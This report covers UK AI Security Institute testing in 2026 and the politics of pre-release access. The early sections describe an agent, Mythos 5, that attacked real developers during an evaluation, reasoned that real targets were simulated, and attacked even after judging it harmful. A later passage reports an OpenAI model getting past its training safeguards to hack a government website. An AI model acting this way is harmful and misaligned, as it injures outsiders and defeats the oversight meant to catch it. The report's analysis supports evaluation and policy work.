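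AISI's most recent evidence on that question comes from its 23 October follow-up to the July incident. During the incident, the Mythos 5 agent considered whether its surroundings were real and wrote in one reasoning trace, "GitHub is genuinely real". It still seems to have decided that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise. If so, AISI's test may have made the model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use, because it might not have targeted people it knew to be real.

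AISI examined this by giving Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and either letting it continue or asking it whether going on would be harmful. In some versions, AISI added that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, adding this information did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated.

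The model wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never the reverse. AISI called this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning favoured conclusions that let it continue its task. Another possible explanation is that a model trained and tested mostly in artificial environments learns to expect them, and would make the same mistakes without any such motive. That explanation doesn't fit the cases in which the model accepted that it would do harm and attacked anyway.

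Anthropic ran its own analysis by replaying the transcript from a particular point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. All the replays start from a run known to have gone wrong, so 83% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack in other tests. But the comparison between models is fair, since they started from the same point under similar conditions.

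These findings make it harder to correct for evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 behaved badly when it suspected a test, so testers can't assume that a model behaves at its best when it suspects one and therefore treat the bad behaviour they see as a minimum. They have to study the particular model to know in which direction to adjust the result.

### Whether the tests created the danger

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, presented the July incident as a reason for more confidence in AISI. He told The Indian Express that identifying such behaviour was "exactly what AISI was set up to do", and that it was vital for Britain to have an organisation that tests AI safety. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was less impressed, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*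 argued that models don't necessarily go rogue by themselves, but that testers can easily set them up to attack.

The critics are right that the test was the immediate cause, because without it the maintainer would not have received the malicious code. AISI connected the agents to the internet, switched off the filters and did not monitor the runs. Ordinary customers cannot get these models in that configuration. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

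However, the testers did not tell any agent to deceive people, and five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action in the same exercise. Together with Anthropic's replays, this suggests that the behaviour depended on the model as well as on the test. In December 2025 the UK government announced that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". That is no longer true, which matters to companies and governments that plan to give such agents long tasks without supervision.

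Narayan was somewhat generous in saying that AISI had caught the behaviour and stopped it quickly. AISI acted quickly in the hour after the alert, but it had missed the behaviour for the three days before. The most serious attempt failed because people outside AISI were careful. AISI also investigated its own mistake, and in August it was still working out the scope of an independent review by METR. Anthropic's analysis provides a partial check, although the company has an interest in how people judge its model.

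The incident is therefore a good reason to test agents, but not to test them on the open internet. With Astra, AISI found the same kind of behaviour in a simulation that put no outsider at risk. A simulation leaves more doubt about what a model would do in reality, but AISI's follow-up suggests that a live connection doesn't remove this doubt. Mythos 5 had one and still treated real people as part of the exercise.

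## September to December 2026: who may test first

AISI had always needed a developer's consent to test a model before release. In September 2026 it emerged that AISI might also need the White House's consent for American models.

### The model AISI did not get

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved partners. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the company had let American organisations, but not AISI, test the model before launch. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations.

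AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, which would mean Anthropic had not singled AISI out. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

Anthropic did not say publicly why it had kept the model in the United States. In its announcement, it said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This suggests that officials had a say in who got the model, but not that they had told Anthropic to exclude AISI. Anthropic also had good reason to ask the government first, since the Commerce Department had used export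 controls in June to stop it from giving two earlier models to foreigners.

### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior administration official said the request was "because they're American companies" and that this had been US policy for every new frontier model.

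The official also gave a security reason, which news outlets reported differently. Stan reported that the White House wanted to make sure American computer systems were secure before partners got the models. Business Standard, which carried Bloomberg's story, wrote that the White House wanted to make sure the models themselves were secure. The first version fits better with the head start that Executive Order 14409 was meant to give the government.

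But giving American agencies a head start doesn't obviously require AISI to wait. They can repair their systems while AISI runs its own tests, as long as AISI keeps the model and its findings secure. If AISI waited, the United States could also lose useful information, because the two countries' testers have shared results since 2024 and sometimes get different ones.

The claim that this had been the policy for "every" new model is also hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra. American officials may have finished their review of Astra before AISI started, or they may have applied the policy unevenly. OpenAI's chief executive said the company had submitted Astra for US review, but did not say whether AISI had to wait for the result.

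The order of testing matters because developers rarely leave much time before a launch. Suppose the company behind the hospital-hacking model finishes it on 1 November and plans to release it on 8 December. If AISI and the Americans start together, both have about five weeks. If the Americans go first and take 30 days, AISI has one week left, which is enough for its light automated tests but hardly enough for expert red-teaming or an uplift study.

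### How much access AISI got back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher (2026) relays the report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* and credits the change to lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister.

Narayan said at Imperial College London the next day that AISI's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he described the recent talks with Washington and the developers as an effort to "retain" access. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

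Narayan's statement is limited evidence of a restoration. Google, which makes Gemini, was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. It had also announced Argon on 30 September, with restricted initial access, so some customers may have had the model before AISI finished testing it. Narayan did not say whether AISI had any unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Better evidence for OpenAI came on 1 December, when AISI published results on a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. For Anthropic, the public evidence still comes mainly from the Telegraph's report.

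| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch | AISI's director, in his letter to Byrne |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release | AISI's director, in the same letter |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Unnamed sources in Politico, and an unnamed British official in Bloomberg |
| A White House order led Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1 | Butcher, from press reports; Anthropic has not confirmed it |
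| AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Narayan, on the record |
| Washington restored access to all three companies' unreleased models | The Telegraph; Narayan confirmed only part of it |
| AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release | OpenAI |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 since the start of September. It had also paused its riskiest cyber tests itself until about 1 October, so Washington did not cause every gap in its testing that autumn.

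Narayan said he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cavanaugh and Camilleri reached a similar conclusion and wanted AISI to depend less on early access by helping British testing companies to grow and by researching ways to verify what AI developers and agents do. This would make AISI more useful if it lost access again, but AISI still could not tell ministers what an unreleased model can do.

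### What AISI learned from GPT-6.2 Astra

The December results show what was at stake in the dispute over access. AISI had spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with much stronger defences than its earlier ones. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no attack path planted for the model to find.

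The network had separate sections for the company's offices, administrators and research. A model started connected to the network but without login details, and had to recover the hashed (scrambled) password of the research section's main administrator account. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

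GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Some news stories reported about five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and TRT Haber put its cost at $50, but those figures seem to describe an unusually fast run. The median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

Even this network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, and AISI had turned off an important Windows defence that did not work well in the simulation. AISI had also removed the models' safeguards. The NCSC cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or escape a capable security team.

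The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and planned to test other companies' models. AISI had expected the network to remain a useful test for much longer, and will now need a harder one.

British officials used the results. AISI shared them with the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, before he spoke to MPs about AI on 30 November, and the NCSC told organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI published its results. The company said it had added stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests, so ordinary users did not get the version AISI tested. Early access may have helped the government prepare before the launch, but other organisations got the detailed warning only afterwards.

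### Who runs American testing

The American testing body, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn. In late September President Trump had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order gave the new term the same legal meaning as the old one for the time being. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean systems more intelligent than people, but the centre's testing is not limited to such systems.

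On 12 October, CNA relayed a story from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. An unnamed White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISSI.

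Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had confirmed the plan when CNA reported on it. If it went ahead, Cairncross would supervise senior testing officials, and his office would reportedly decide when foreign testers could start. That might speed up decisions and prevent delays like the one in 2025, when Commerce reportedly held back results on a DeepSeek model for months. The arrangement would also bring the testers closer to officials with a political interest in the results.

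CAISSI is small for the role the US government wants it to play. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This comparison leaves out the National Security Agency and other bodies that also test models under Executive Order 14409. But Britain was widening the gap between the two civilian institutes. In October it promised AISI another £120 million, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

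#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). They promised to evaluate their models internally, have independent outside auditors check them, and give their boards a role in oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

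Outside auditors could examine how a company works as well as its finished model, but the public can learn from them only what they are allowed to publish. Byrne raised this problem with Burnham in November, in an exchange he published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may protect real secrets, but readers can't tell which ones if the company decides what to remove.

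#### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to recommend how the government should respond to advances in AI. It will look at cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report hacks and breaches. TechRadar took the new body as a sign that the administration could not rely on companies' promises alone. That may be right, but the Force only advises, and Trump could keep the voluntary system whatever it recommends.

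### From release to development

Testing a model before release cannot prevent harm it does during training. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website that held health statistics. Testers who received that model two weeks before its launch would have been too late to prevent the hack.

AISI responded to this problem on 12 October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The paper argued that recent progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks were now appearing earlier, during development. It set out the technical practices and controls AISI considered most urgent, and AISI offered to work on them with developers and other technical bodies, including CAISSI. The results could later become formal standards, but AISI said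 it was not trying to impose requirements.

There are at least three reasons to look at development as well as release:

- **Agents in training.** A model may have internet access, tools and little supervision for months before outsiders test it. AISI's own July incident happened during an evaluation, with no public launch involved.
- **AI that builds AI.** Companies now use their models to help develop the next ones. A flawed model could affect its successor before anyone outside the company has seen either.
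- **Theft.** Someone who steals a model's weights before release gets the model without waiting for the launch. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' security could not stop a hostile state from doing this, according to Butcher.

The second concern was central to AISI's letter to Burnham on 29 November. AISI wrote that AI could come to advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it remained "highly uncertain" about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI also warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI did not claim to have tested a model that could build its successor unaided.

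AISI had already begun testing companies' internal systems. In July it published early lessons from attacking the systems that frontier developers use to monitor their own AI agents. Such tests are useful whether or not a model is about to be released.

#### The American guidance on incidents

CAISSI took a similar step four days after AISI. With the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, it published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the main definition, under which a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine limits the operator has set, explicitly or implicitly.

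An attacker's instructions count as instructions under this definition, so agent hijacking is an ordinary security incident. In the July case, AISI had given the agents no rule against deceiving people, but the case would probably still qualify as a control incident because the definition includes implicit limits.

The guidance tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their set-up. Developers should give each agent only the access it needs, limit its connections to an approved list, and be able to stop it quickly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that developers should notify the government of a problem and confirm it is contained before letting agents resume work. AISI had made similar changes to its own tests, which is some evidence that they are practical. But the guidance is voluntary, and a developer that hides an incident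 may face no penalty unless another law requires it to report.

### What governments can compel

Nearly everything in these months rested on agreement, as it had in 2024, when MPs were trying to find out which companies gave AISI access. The European Union and some American states have gone further:

| Arrangement | What it can compel | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's agreements | Nothing | AISI has tested models since 2023 |
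| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | OpenAI says it submitted GPT-6 Astra |
| White House accord | Nothing | Six companies signed in September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Documents, access to a model, and corrective measures, backed by fines | Enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026; no public sign of a compelled evaluation or fine |
| Illinois audit law | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | None; the audits start in 2028 |

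The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the law, or to investigate serious EU-wide risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a remote interface or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

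The Commission isn't a routine first tester under these powers, because it needs one of the legal grounds for an evaluation and the Act's duties on providers generally apply to models they put on the EU market. Those duties probably wouldn't cover a model that a company gives only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The Commission may have requested documents or access without announcing it, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that it has done nothing.

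The Illinois law requires a yearly audit of a company's practices rather than a test of each model before launch. The auditors will be independent of the company, but they won't be a government testing team like AISI's. Nobody yet knows how thorough the audits will be.

Some binding rules already apply during development. Under California's frontier AI law, New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) and the EU's code of practice, developers are expected to manage the risks of using their models internally and report the risks that remain, according to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Officials can learn about a model from these reports before its launch, but they rely on the company's account rather than their own tests.

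#### Whether Britain should compel access

In November a committee of MPs called for Britain to have binding powers too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including no legal right of access to models, weak controls on what developers do before release, and no power to stop a deployment. The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access nor action when AISI and a company disagree about a danger.

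The government's announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill are narrower. They would tighten the rules on how critical infrastructure operators report AI-related security breaches. A hospital might have to report an attack by an AI agent, but this duty would not require the developer to let AISI test the agent.

On 30 November, Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. He described them as the start of a conversation and suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham wants countries to agree a compact during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

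A British access law would help if a company refused to cooperate, because Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But such a law might not have got AISI a copy of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering outside the United States. If the US government used export controls, as it did in June, a British order could also require a company to do something American law forbade. For the most capable American models, Britain would still need an understanding with the US government.
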